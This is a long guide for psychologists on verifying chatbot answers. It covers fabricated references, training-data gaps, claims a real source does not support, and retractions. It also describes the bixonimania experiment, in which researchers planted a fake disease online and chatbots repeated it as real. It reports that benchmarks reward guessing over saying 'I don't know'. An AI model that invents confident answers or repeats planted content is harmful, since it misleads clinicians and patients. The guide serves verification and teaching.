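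The proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is only partly true of references. A model can infer that a trial on binge eating was probably published in an eating disorders journal by someone who often publishes there, but it can't infer the title or whether the trial exists. This may be why fabricated references look so plausible.

The theory also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. The last assumption probably fails for clinicians, who have little reason to ask a model about things they already know.

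Later training can take a model below this minimum by teaching it to abstain. A simple program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. But nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most, so these tests still reward guessing.

An invented answer tends to change when the user asks again, because nothing in the data determines it. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or three runs. A psychologist still shouldn't discard references that came up only once, because on a thinly researched topic they may well include a real but obscure trial.

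### Five kinds of gap

A model may lack information about a topic for reasons other than a shortage of research, and what a practitioner should do depends on the reason.

Linardon and colleagues tested rare conditions, of which body dysmorphic disorder was the least studied. Besides inventing references, a model may use findings about a better-known, related disorder. Body dysmorphic disorder is in the same chapter of the DSM-5-TR as obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a statement about how well patients respond to medication could come from the larger literature on obsessive-compulsive disorder. The psychologist should look up every reference and check which diagnosis the participants had. Starting with a recent systematic review is usually quicker, since a small field has few trials and a good review will list most of them.

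Guidance that changed after a model's training cutoff produces a different kind of error. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration ended a programme that required prescribers to register patients taking the antipsychotic clozapine and report their blood counts. A model with an earlier cutoff will describe the programme as if it were still in force. It can cite a real document that supports the claim but is out of date, so the claim will pass the first three checks. Even if a model was trained a little later, its training data will contain the old rule far more often than the new one. Satodiya (2026) warns in *Generative AI for the Clinical Psychopharmacologist*, published in *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, that models may miss new drug labelling and safety notices unless they have access to current sources. He advises prescribers to check the facts that matter most, including doses,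 contraindications, interactions and monitoring.

The cutoff isn't a sharp edge, because researchers keep citing and discussing a paper for years after it appears. A model has therefore seen relatively little about the last few years before its cutoff. In Naser's test, every one of the ten models hallucinated more when the prompt asked for "recent" references than when it asked for "seminal" ones, 74.1% against 55.0% overall. (Both figures exceed the study's average of 42%, so they presumably come from only some of the prompts.)

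*GhostCite* (2026) reports a steeper rise in fabrication among references that models generated on computer science topics, from 27.6% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. The models wrote these dates, so part of the rise may only mean that models tend to put recent years on invented papers. Either way, a reference with a recent date deserves more suspicion. For anything that a guideline panel or regulator may have revised, the psychologist should start from the issuing body's website and use the model, if at all, to help her read the document.

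Test manuals and norms are missing from much of the training data because publishers sell them only to qualified buyers. There seems to be no direct measurement of how often models get norms wrong, but Naser's figures suggest that models do worse on restricted material. Between 77% and 92% of the references he could confirm were free to read, compared with only about half of the published literature. Norms also have to be looked up, because no general rule gives the standard score for 23 correct answers at age 71. A model may have learned some values from websites or student theses, possibly from an older edition.

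A model is more likely to give the correct cut-off for a free questionnaire than for a restricted test. The usual cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, appears in thousands of papers. For any restricted test, the psychologist should take the number from the manual and ignore the model's, even when it looks right.

Languages and cultures with little text online leave gaps that are harder to see, because the model still answers fluently. In Zimbabwe, people often describe distress as *kufungisisa*, Shona for "thinking too much." The DSM-5-TR lists the term, so a model can probably define it. If a psychologist asks which treatment works for it, the answer may be based on trials with depressed English speakers, with no indication that it is.

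The evidence for this kind of gap is weak. Naser cites a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues for hallucination rates above 80% in prompts about lower-income countries. Linardon and colleagues also cite a Mugaanyi study, but they say it compared the natural sciences with the humanities and tested only GPT-3.5. They may be citing different papers. The 80% figure needs to be traced to its source before anyone relies on it.

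Even within a single language, some patients may be missing from the data. Severe depression makes people withdraw, including from social media, and Tahseen (2026) hypothesizes in *When AI Colludes* that public text probably under-represents them. No one has measured this in actual training data. A psychologist whose patient belongs to a group that writes little online, or writes in another language, should ask where the evidence comes from before asking how strong it is. They may also get more help from a colleague who knows the community than from improving the prompt.

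When negative trials go unpublished, they are missing from both a psychologist's reading and an AI model's training data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the Food and Drug Administration with the journal literature. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 had been published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, only three had been published as such. Most of the others were unpublished, and the rest were published in a way that made them look positive. A model trained on the journals will tend to overstate how well such a drug works, and so will a diligent psychologist who reads them. Checking the model's references won't reveal the problem, because the papers are real and support its claims. When a treatment is new and every published trial is positive, the psychologist should search a trial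 registry for studies that ended without reported results, and she should put less weight on the size of the published effect.

### When retrieval helps

Retrieval helps most when the missing information exists and is free online.

| Gap | What a search can add | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | The few trials that exist | Trials that no one has run |
| Guidance after the cutoff | The current version, if it is public | A guarantee that the model follows it over what it learned earlier |
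| Restricted tests | The publisher's description of the test | The norm tables |
| Language or culture | Local studies that an index covers | Norms that no one has collected |
| Unpublished trials | Registry entries and some regulators' reviews | Results that no one has released |

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) show that search can reduce fabrication. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they put four questions about a type of heart pacemaker to ChatGPT-5, with web search available, and to three literature search tools. When they asked for up to ten references at a time, none of the four tools fabricated any.

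They then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists of clinical studies only, and it fabricated 10 of the 59 references. Nine of the ten were in one list of 22, on a broad topic where research is still developing, while the two established topics had none. All the fabrications came after the eleventh reference, so nine of the last eleven in the list of 22 didn't exist.

Di Febo and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 fabricates references when a user asks for more than the available evidence can supply. That can't fully explain the fabrication, because they asked for 22 references to match the 22 studies in a published systematic review on the topic. Enough real studies existed, but the model failed to find them. The emerging topic also had the longest list, so it is impossible to tell whether the thin research or the list's length caused the fabrication. Either way, a psychologist can take the simple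 precaution of asking for ten references or fewer.

Kalai and colleagues add that models are also rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing. If an answer about a rare condition has no links, the psychologist should therefore assume that it is based only on training data.

### Why outsiders are worst placed to notice

A specialist in eating disorders has probably read most of the dozen or so trials of digital treatments for binge eating, so she will question a model's citation of one she has never heard of. A psychologist who mainly treats anxiety doesn't know the trials well enough to do this, and she is also more likely to ask a model about them, since the specialist already knows the answer. The psychologist's training probably covered depression far more thoroughly than body dysmorphic disorder, so her knowledge is limited in much the same areas as the model's.

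The errors are also of a kind that casual checks miss. According to Naser, an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that fabricated references often combined real authors with invented titles. In the three-disorder study, 33 of the fabricated citations came with a DOI, and 21 of those opened a real article on something unrelated. An outsider who recognises an author's name, or sees that the link works, may stop there. (Linardon and colleagues didn't test readers, so how often this happens is unknown.)

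Outside her own field, then, the psychologist does better to open the guideline or a recent review before asking the model, and note the main trials it relies on. She can then compare the model's answer with her notes. If the answer leaves out those trials, or cites older ones that the guideline or review doesn't mention, she knows where to start checking.

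## Does the source support the claim? Scientists questioning a model about their own papers

A reference can have every author and page number right and still not support the model's claim. The people who wrote the cited work are best placed to notice this. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) therefore had scientists question a language model about their own papers.

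Two researchers, one in aircraft noise and one in testing materials without damaging them, wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers. For each question, a retrieval system selected up to 60 relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model that the team could run on its own computers. The team instructed the model to answer only from those sentences, cite the paper and section, and say when they didn't contain the answer. The researchers commented on every answer, and the team sorted the comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists, all recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the classification scheme with 120 questions about their own papers.

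| Category | Example from the answers |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Reported differences of up to 16%, where the paper gives 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Cited page 13 of a ten-page article |
| Incomplete answer | Named four measurements of a microphone's performance, but left out the test conditions needed to interpret them |
| Misread question | Described the properties and uses of an optical device when asked how people make it |
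| Failed synthesis | Announced a theme common to three papers when there were four, and took the content from the fourth |
| Formatting | Referred to points A and B without defining them |
| System failure | Stated that a paper did not specify its microphone design, which was the subject of the whole paper |

Checking each sentence against the source can miss some of these errors, because an answer can mislead by omission even when the source supports every sentence. One researcher asked how the team had tested a large microphone array before putting it into regular use. The model named a place and a year, reported that only 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing, and said that the sensors had faced extremes of temperature and humidity. The researcher judged the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, which the team had run first. Most of what the team learned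 about improving the array came from that early testing.

The answer about the optical device had a similar fault. It didn't answer the question, although the scientist said, "None of it's wrong." A psychologist would have the same problem if they asked how well a therapy works and got a well-sourced account of how it is supposed to work. Checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

A statement that a paper doesn't report something also needs checking. One answer was that a paper gave no specific numerical results, but they were in a table on page 8. If a psychologist asks how many patients dropped out of a trial, the number may be in a flow diagram, and a system that reads only the running text will miss it. The scientists liked it when the model replied that it couldn't answer, but some of those replies were wrong.

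Mixtral 8x7B is now an old model and could not read figures, so current systems probably make fewer of these errors. The study also counts how many experts noticed each kind of error, so it can't show how often an answer contains one. It is more useful as a list of errors to look for.

### What the experts checked

Each of the ten scientists first read the answers without any guidance, commenting aloud as they read. All ten compared the answers with their papers and caught places where the model had misinterpreted the content. Eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point. But only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others noticed wrong citations only by chance, as when one scientist spotted errors in their own name.

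In the second part of the session, the scientists checked the answers using a list of more than 30 questions taken from the error scheme. One question asked whether every detail of a citation was correct, including authors, year, title and DOI. This time, eight scientists found false citation details, according to the table of results, although only five appear in the text. The scientists found few additional factual errors with the list, presumably because they had already found most of them.

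Everyone used the list second, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the answers. A comparison group that reread them without a list would have settled this. The scientists also found the list tiring.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists skipped the citations because they were short of time and didn't know that models invent them. Another likely reason is that they had written the papers and didn't need references to find them. The result is still useful for a psychologist, because checking citation details takes little effort. She can follow a reminder to do so without knowing the field, whereas a reminder to look for missing main points helps only if she knows what they are.

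### How to test support

It helps to record separately whether a source is real and whether it contains the information. In *Prompt matters* (2024), reviewers of chatbot answers about a urological condition sorted citations into four groups this way. One group contained real sources that lacked the cited information. Another contained links that led to a different source from the one cited, though that source did have the information.

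A psychologist can test support in four steps.

1. She splits the answer into single claims, since one citation may not cover them all.
2. She finds the passage. Searching the document for a number or an unusual term is usually quickest, but she should also read the surrounding paragraph and any table it mentions. If she can't find a passage, she can't count the source as support.
3. She compares the passage with the claim on six points: the population, the intervention, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the strength of the wording.
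4. She rewrites the claim so that it says no more than the passage does, or looks for a better source.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues for checking and correcting each claim in a long answer separately, even when the model drew on retrieved medical texts.

Suppose the psychologist asks whether drinking less would help her patient with nightmares. The model answers that "reducing alcohol use lowers nightmares by 30% in people with PTSD" and cites a survey. (The answer and survey are invented.) She opens the survey and compares its findings with the model's claim.

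| | The model's answer | The survey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with PTSD | 400 male veterans, about half of them with PTSD |
| Intervention | Drinking less | None; the researchers asked how much each man drank |
| Comparison | Drinking as before | Heavier and lighter drinkers at a single point in time |
| Outcome | Nightmares | Total score on a PTSD questionnaire |
| Size | A 30% reduction | A correlation of 0.30 |
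| Wording | "Lowers" | "Was associated with" |

The model's answer fails on all six points, although the survey exists and covers both alcohol and PTSD. Its most serious error is treating a correlation as a cause. Heavy drinking may worsen PTSD symptoms, but the symptoms may also lead people to drink, or something else, such as chronic pain, may increase both. The psychologist suspected that her patient drinks to avoid her memories, and the survey fits that explanation as well as it fits the model's claim.

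The 30% is also a misreading. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so differences in drinking account for about 9% (0.30²) of the differences in symptom scores among these men. She can't tell from that figure how far anyone's symptoms would fall if they drank less.

The survey supports only a much weaker claim, that heavier drinkers among these veterans tended to report more severe symptoms. The original claim remains unverified until she finds something like a trial that randomly assigned people with PTSD to either a programme for cutting down on alcohol or a comparison group, then counted nightmares in both.

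An answer can cite a real trial and still mislead by how it reports the size of an effect. If a treatment cuts the relapse rate from 4% to 2%, it has halved relapses and prevented two per hundred patients. Both descriptions are correct, but a patient deciding whether to accept side effects will probably find the second more helpful. When an answer gives only a percentage reduction, the psychologist should look for the original numbers.

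She also has to repeat the comparison if a model polishes the text afterwards. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers who use language models for academic writing. They found that rewriting could subtly change a sentence's meaning and move a citation from one idea to another. A citation she has already checked can therefore end up attached to a claim it never supported. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but comparing the edited paragraph with the previous version takes little time.

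### How often a real source falls short

The best-known measurement for medical answers comes from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, creates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, and tests whether the sources support the statements. According to Everything PR News, a trade site for public relations, nearly half of one system's full responses were not fully supported. A trade site's summary is a weak source for a medical result, so it would be better to quote that figure from the paper itself.

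A response counts toward that figure if even one of its statements lacks support, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all statements were unsupported. Long answers also have more chances to fail than short ones. Even so, a psychologist who has confirmed one sentence in a paragraph can't treat the whole paragraph as checked.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on AI and health misinformation, reports that in the SourceCheckup results, valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model had looked up documents first.

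SourceCheckup uses a language model as the judge, which introduces some error. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with medical experts about the relevance of sources 88% of the time. For the published version, doctors assessed answers independently, and their judgements supported the main result.

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran a comparable test of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, and found that Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All three did better than GPT-4, a general chatbot model. The range covers hallucinations in general, so it doesn't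 show how often a real case failed to support the sentence that cited it.

Both tests used old systems, and neither covered psychotherapy. They are good evidence that a system can cite real documents and still make unsupported claims, but poor evidence of how often a tool does so in 2026. A clinic choosing a tool would learn more by asking it twenty of the clinic's own questions and checking each claim in the answers.

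Software can do part of this work. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, describe an open-source search engine that splits its answers into single claims. A second model, trained for this task, then compares each claim with PubMed abstracts and classifies it as supported, contradicted or neither. They report that this component outperformed GPT-4 on HealthVer, a standard set of health claims.

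Such a tool could catch the error about drinking and nightmares if it treats "was associated with" and "lowers" as different claims. But it works from abstracts, which leave things out, and it can't assess a point that the answer never mentions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect software to help with citation details and page numbers, but think detecting missed main points is much harder to automate.

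### How often people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) ran an online survey between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 respondents who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

Nearly all the respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland, and about a quarter were students. The researchers recruited them through their university, LinkedIn and email, and did not study clinicians checking clinical claims. During the survey, respondents saw an example of a hallucination, which immediately reduced some people's trust and may have made others more cautious in their answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

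People who say they "always" verify probably overstate what they do. Some respondents who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries without question. Checking whether the source supports the claim matters most for summaries, because the source certainly exists and the reader may feel no need to open it. The ten NASA scientists compared every answer with their papers, and most would probably have said they checked carefully, yet nine didn't set out to check the citations. Researchers can't distinguish these habits if they ask only whether people "verify".

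Selective checking is sensible if people choose the right claims to check. Many respondents said they looked things up when the stakes were high, but others did so only when an answer looked odd. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. Doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described similar habits in interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026). They said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the answer, or challenged the model with further questions. Some also looked at whether its sources were reliable.

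A doctor relying on gut feeling may well notice a dose that is ten times too high, but is less likely to question the claim about nightmares, which sounds plausible and cites a real survey on the right topic. A reliable source doesn't help if it doesn't support the claim. For claims that will affect treatment or go into a report, the psychologist should therefore decide to open the source before she forms a view of the answer.

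### Finding what the answer leaves out

Every check so far starts from something the model wrote. The psychologist can follow up a doubtful number or a strange citation, but a missing point gives her nothing to follow up. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a September 2026 report for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association. They write that a practitioner's existing knowledge limits what she can verify, because "an omission is invisible to a psychologist who cannot name what is missing." The report is guidance from a work group, not the association's policy, and they present this argument without testing it.

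The microphone study strengthens the argument. The researcher noticed the missing test because they had written the paper. One of the ten NASA scientists worried that readers who didn't know a paper couldn't tell that the model had ignored an important section. Eight of the ten noticed without help that the model had missed a main point, but they were reading about their own work. A psychologist reading about someone else's work should expect to do worse.

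Answers about procedures need especially careful checking. In the NASA team's analysis, incomplete answers made up 44% of the errors on questions about how researchers had carried out a study, a higher share than for any other type of question. There were only nine such questions, so the percentage is very uncertain. But the pattern is plausible, because a paper often scatters the steps of a procedure over several sections, and a system that retrieves separate sentences can easily miss one. A model's outline of a therapy protocol may have the same gaps, so the psychologist should compare it with the treatment manual before using it.

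The best remedy is to write down what a complete answer must contain before reading the model's. For the question about prolonged exposure, the psychologist's list might include:

- what the trials compared the therapy with;
- how many patients dropped out;
- whether the trials admitted people who drink heavily;
- which other treatments work about as well;
- when the guideline advises caution.

If the model's answer covers only the first item, she has four specific points to look up. Without the list, she might have read a fluent paragraph about symptom reduction and felt it answered her question. The answer may also include a point that isn't on her list. It may be a real point she didn't know about, but she has to check that it has support.

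The list should come first because reading the answer can influence what she thinks belongs on it. Cooper and colleagues similarly advise psychologists to reason independently, whenever feasible, before consulting a model. But the evidence for this method is indirect. The NASA scientists used their list after reading the answers, and its questions were general, such as whether the answer had ignored any major topic. Readers prompted by such a question to recheck the answer must still work out for themselves what is missing.

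A list the psychologist writes from memory has the same gaps as her knowledge. The headings of a practice guideline and the outcomes in a recent systematic review are better starting points, because other people have already decided what matters. She can also ask the model what it left out, which may produce useful suggestions, but it may omit the same point again. Cooper and colleagues suggest that supervisors ask trainees what an AI answer assumed and omitted. An experienced psychologist working outside her field could ask a colleague the same questions, and someone who treats both trauma and addiction would probably ask about the drinking straight away.

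## Can the source be trusted? The invented disease bixonimania

A source can exist, be cited correctly and support the claim, and still be worthless. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, showed this with bixonimania, an eye condition that she and her team invented. Its supposed cause was blue light from screens, and its symptoms were discoloured eyelids and sore eyes. She told Scientific American in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show the medical and psychology students she teaches how text from the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers.

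The name first appeared online in March 2024. The team then posted two preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed, on 26 April and 6 May. Chatbots soon described the condition as real. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the chatbots' answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, Gemini also advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and the search engine Perplexity gave the disease's prevalence as one person in 90,000.

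Some of these answers came from questions that already named bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The experiment tested only one invented disease, so it can't show how often chatbots repeat invented conditions.

She attributes the result mainly to training data, but the dates suggest that web search was at least partly responsible. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and these answers appeared within weeks, some before the second preprint existed. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a hoax the day after it appears.

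The claim then reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence calls bixonimania an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editorial staff lost confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance" because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it. The preprint's page, now headed *Withdrawn*, describes the content as fabricated.

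### What the companies replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told *Nature* that the company's technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. NDTV reports that Google replied that the early answers came from an older model. Google also says its tools encourage users to check sensitive information with professionals, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*.

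The problem persisted in March 2026, though newer models may well be better. ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later called it real. Perplexity was still calling it an emerging disease that month, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

Answers improved after *Nature* published its report. Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none mentioned bixonimania. All three answered that it wasn't a real disease when asked about it by name. But in May, when the *Hindustan Times* columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, it didn't recognise the word and suggested that it might be a typo or a joke. By then many articles about the hoax were online, so a correct answer about bixonimania is poor evidence that a chatbot would recognise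 the next invented disease as fake.

### Which checks the claim passes

Suppose a chatbot had told the psychologist in 2025 that blue light can cause bixonimania, and cited the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024). The preprint was online, so the source existed. The citation could have given the correct authors, title and year, as the *Cureus* paper's reference does. The preprint also supports the claim, because it reports a randomised trial in which blue light darkened the skin around the eyes.

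The claim fails only the fourth check, whether the source is trustworthy. The fifth doesn't apply because no patient has the disease. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, funded the work "in advanced trickery". The paper's methods section describes the participants as "made-up individuals" and defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The results mention skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

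The abstract contains the odd wavelengths and skin types, but not the made-up participants or the funding. A reader who stopped there could mistake the paper for a small, ordinary trial, and a retrieval system that had only the abstract could treat it as one.

Several checks would have exposed the preprint, though each can fail with a better forgery or a real discovery.

| Check | What it would have shown | Where it can fail |
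|---|---|---|
| Read the whole paper | Made-up participants and absurd funders | A serious fraud contains no jokes |
| Identify the authors and institution | A university and a lead author that don't exist | A fraud can use real names, and new researchers have no record |
| See whether it was peer reviewed | A "not peer-reviewed" label at the top of the page | Reviewers miss things, as they did at *Cureus* |
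| Look for independent reports | Nothing that didn't lead back to the same team | Repeated claims can look like separate findings |
| Look in a diagnostic manual | No entry in the ICD-11 | A recently discovered condition may not have an entry yet |

The psychologist should start with the manual and the peer-review label, because checking them takes seconds. She might also have noticed the name, which Osmanovic Thunström chose because "-mania" is a psychiatric ending that no real eye condition would have.

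A reader can also quickly check the preprint's reference list. Three of its nine entries have bixonimania in the title, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team introduced the word. Looking up those titles in an index would have been enough to raise suspicion, even for a reader who knew nothing about skin.

A model can miss such clues even when it has the whole text. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, describes a study of 20 language models. The models elaborated on false information more often when it looked like a clinical paper or discharge note than when it looked like a social media post. So the psychologist shouldn't take a source's professional layout as a sign that a model has judged it well.

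### When several sources are one source

By the end of 2024, the psychologist could have found two preprints, a peer-reviewed paper and several chatbots that presented bixonimania as real. All of them depended on the same team's invention, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the disease existed.

A made-up example shows how little a dependent source adds. Suppose the psychologist gives a newly described condition a 50% chance of being real, and a certain kind of source reports a condition as real 90% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't. The first report triples her odds (0.9/0.3 = 3), raising the probability from 50% to 75%. A second report, by researchers who examined their own patients, triples the odds again, raising the probability to 90%.

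Now suppose that nine times out of ten the second source copies the first, and otherwise it reports independently. It will then confirm the condition 99% of the time if the condition is real (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 93% of the time if it isn't (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). The odds grow by a factor of only 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06, and the probability goes from 75% to 76%. It would take eighteen such sources to add as much as one independent report.

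Agreement between models has the same weakness. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and their search tools can return the same pages. For a rare term, every model's answer may come from a single web page.

To count independent sources, the psychologist can follow each reference back to someone who collected data. For the *Cureus* paper, Banchhor and colleagues did examine patients, and those with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, compared with 6.6 hours for those with severe ones. But only 11 patients had severe dark circles and the study had no control group, so at most it supports a link between screen time and ordinary dark circles. These results could be mistaken for separate evidence of bixonimania, but the paper's only source for that condition is the preprint.

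Osmanovic Thunström says that the *Cureus* paper made the condition look more real to chatbots, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is her interpretation, since in the interview she does not compare chatbots' answers from before and after the paper. If she is right, a model could have cited the journal as confirmation of a claim that came from the preprint.

Much of the news coverage also repeats a single source, *Nature*, and some details change. Straight Arrow News gives a figure of one person in 90,000, but the article for nurses gives 90,000 people worldwide. (These happen to be almost the same number, since the world has about eight billion people.) According to the headline of the nurses' article, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the article gives no evidence for that figure. The interview and the new chatbot tests add their own information, while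 another summary of *Nature*'s report adds almost none.

### Looking up a retraction

A psychologist might come across the *Cureus* paper because of its data on body dysmorphic disorder, not blue light. Banchhor and colleagues screened their 250 patients for the disorder and found it in four, or 1.6%. They cite a prevalence of around 9% to 12% in dermatology clinics generally, and found no earlier study of the disorder in people with dark circles. A model asked about this topic could easily give the 1.6% figure with an accurate reference.

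Since the retraction, that figure has been an unverified claim. The notice contains no allegation that the authors invented patients, so the 1.6% may be correct, but the editors have lost confidence in the whole paper. She should look for another study or leave the number out.

She can look up a retraction in a few minutes.

1. She opens the article on the journal's own site through its DOI and looks for a notice, or for "Retracted" in the title.
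2. She searches for the title in PubMed, which links retracted articles to their notices.
3. She searches the Retraction Watch Database, which is free and includes journals that PubMed doesn't cover.
4. If the source is a preprint, she opens its page on the server and looks for a withdrawal statement.
5. She reads the notice for the reason, because a dispute over authorship casts less doubt on a finding than unreliable data.

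Publishers usually keep a retracted article online and mark it, as the journal *Bioengineered* promises to do in *Statement of Retraction* (2026), a notice about an unrelated cancer study. A PDF that the psychologist downloaded before the retraction won't show the mark, so if she cites the paper in a report, she should look it up again shortly before signing.

The absence of a retraction notice is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. Cureus reports 227 retractions among the 108,394 articles it had published by the end of April 2026, or 0.2%. That low rate could mean either that few of its papers are bad or that few of the bad ones are noticed. In this case, the retraction came sixteen months after publication, and only after a journalist had asked about the paper.

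Language models did badly at this check in 2025. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The researchers asked about quality rather than retraction status, but a competent reviewer would have mentioned a retraction.

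Search tools can miss retractions too. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of them without mentioning the retractions. The magazine repeated the test in August, after the tool's maker had added better retraction data, and Consensus cited five. This was a large improvement, but the tool was still not reliable enough to replace the lookup.

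### People also cite papers they haven't read

Researchers cited unread and retracted papers long before chatbots existed, so AI doesn't deserve all the blame for this. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and found that only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. The researchers who cited the preprint in *Cureus* may not have used AI at all. NDTV treats their citation as a sign that researchers rely on AI-generated references, but the preprint existed and its link worked, so an ordinary web search could have led them to it. However they found it, they can't have read it carefully, and neither the reviewers nor the editors noticed.

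Chatbots make the old problem worse in some ways. They repeated the claim within weeks, while the journal article took about seven months to do so. They can also separate a claim from the clues that would discredit it. A reader of the *Cureus* paper could follow the reference and find Sideshow Bob in a few minutes, but a patient can't do that if the chatbot gives no link. *Cureus* can also attach a correction to its article, but the people who received a false answer from a chatbot in April 2024 will probably never hear that it was wrong.

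Chatbots are in one way easier to correct than published papers, because a developer can change the answers for all future users at once, while old PDFs of a retracted paper stay in circulation. But the corrections about bixonimania followed an article in one of the world's best-known journals, and most false claims never get that much attention.

A patient may arrive with a diagnosis that a chatbot took from a bad source. The psychologist can ask to see the chatbot's answer and any links, and check the source before discussing the diagnosis. Even if the disease is invented, the patient's symptoms may be real, and someone with sore eyes should see a doctor.

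## Claims about one patient: AI-drafted psychological reports

A psychological report consists mostly of statements about one person, such as what he scored on a memory test, how he behaved during it and why he struggles at school. If a language model drafts the report, the psychologist has to check most of these statements against the patient's file. For some, she can rely only on her own judgement.

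The most direct test of such drafts so far measured psychologists' opinions of their quality, which are easier to measure than whether the drafts are correct. In *Human vs. Machine*, a 2025 preprint, Lockwood, Farmer and colleagues had 249 licensed US psychologists rate reports on invented children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), intellectual disability, depression or anxiety. People wrote some of the reports and GPT-4 wrote the others, all from the same mock test results. Each psychologist rated one human-written report and one GPT-4 report without knowing which was which.

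The preprint's abstract indicates which reports did better but gives no percentages. The percentages below come from *Are AI Psychological and Psychiatric Reports Accurate?*, an article by NovoPsych, which sells an AI tool for writing reports. Anyone who wants to quote them should first confirm them in the full preprint.

| | GPT-4's reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Summary rated average or better | 52% | 65% |
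| Recommendations rated average or better | 73% | 55% |
| Psychologists comfortable signing | 43.1% | 49.6% |
| Psychologists who preferred this report | 36% | 49% |
| Average writing time | 91.5 seconds | 2.5 hours |

The abstract reports differences in the same direction and adds that most psychologists were uncomfortable with both kinds of report. This may not be a criticism of the writing, since psychologists should be reluctant to sign a report on a child they have never met.

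GPT-4's lead on recommendations is consistent with an old complaint that psychologists' recommendations are vague. But a specific recommendation can still be wrong for the child. For example, extra time in exams may do little for a boy who works at a normal speed but loses track of the instructions.

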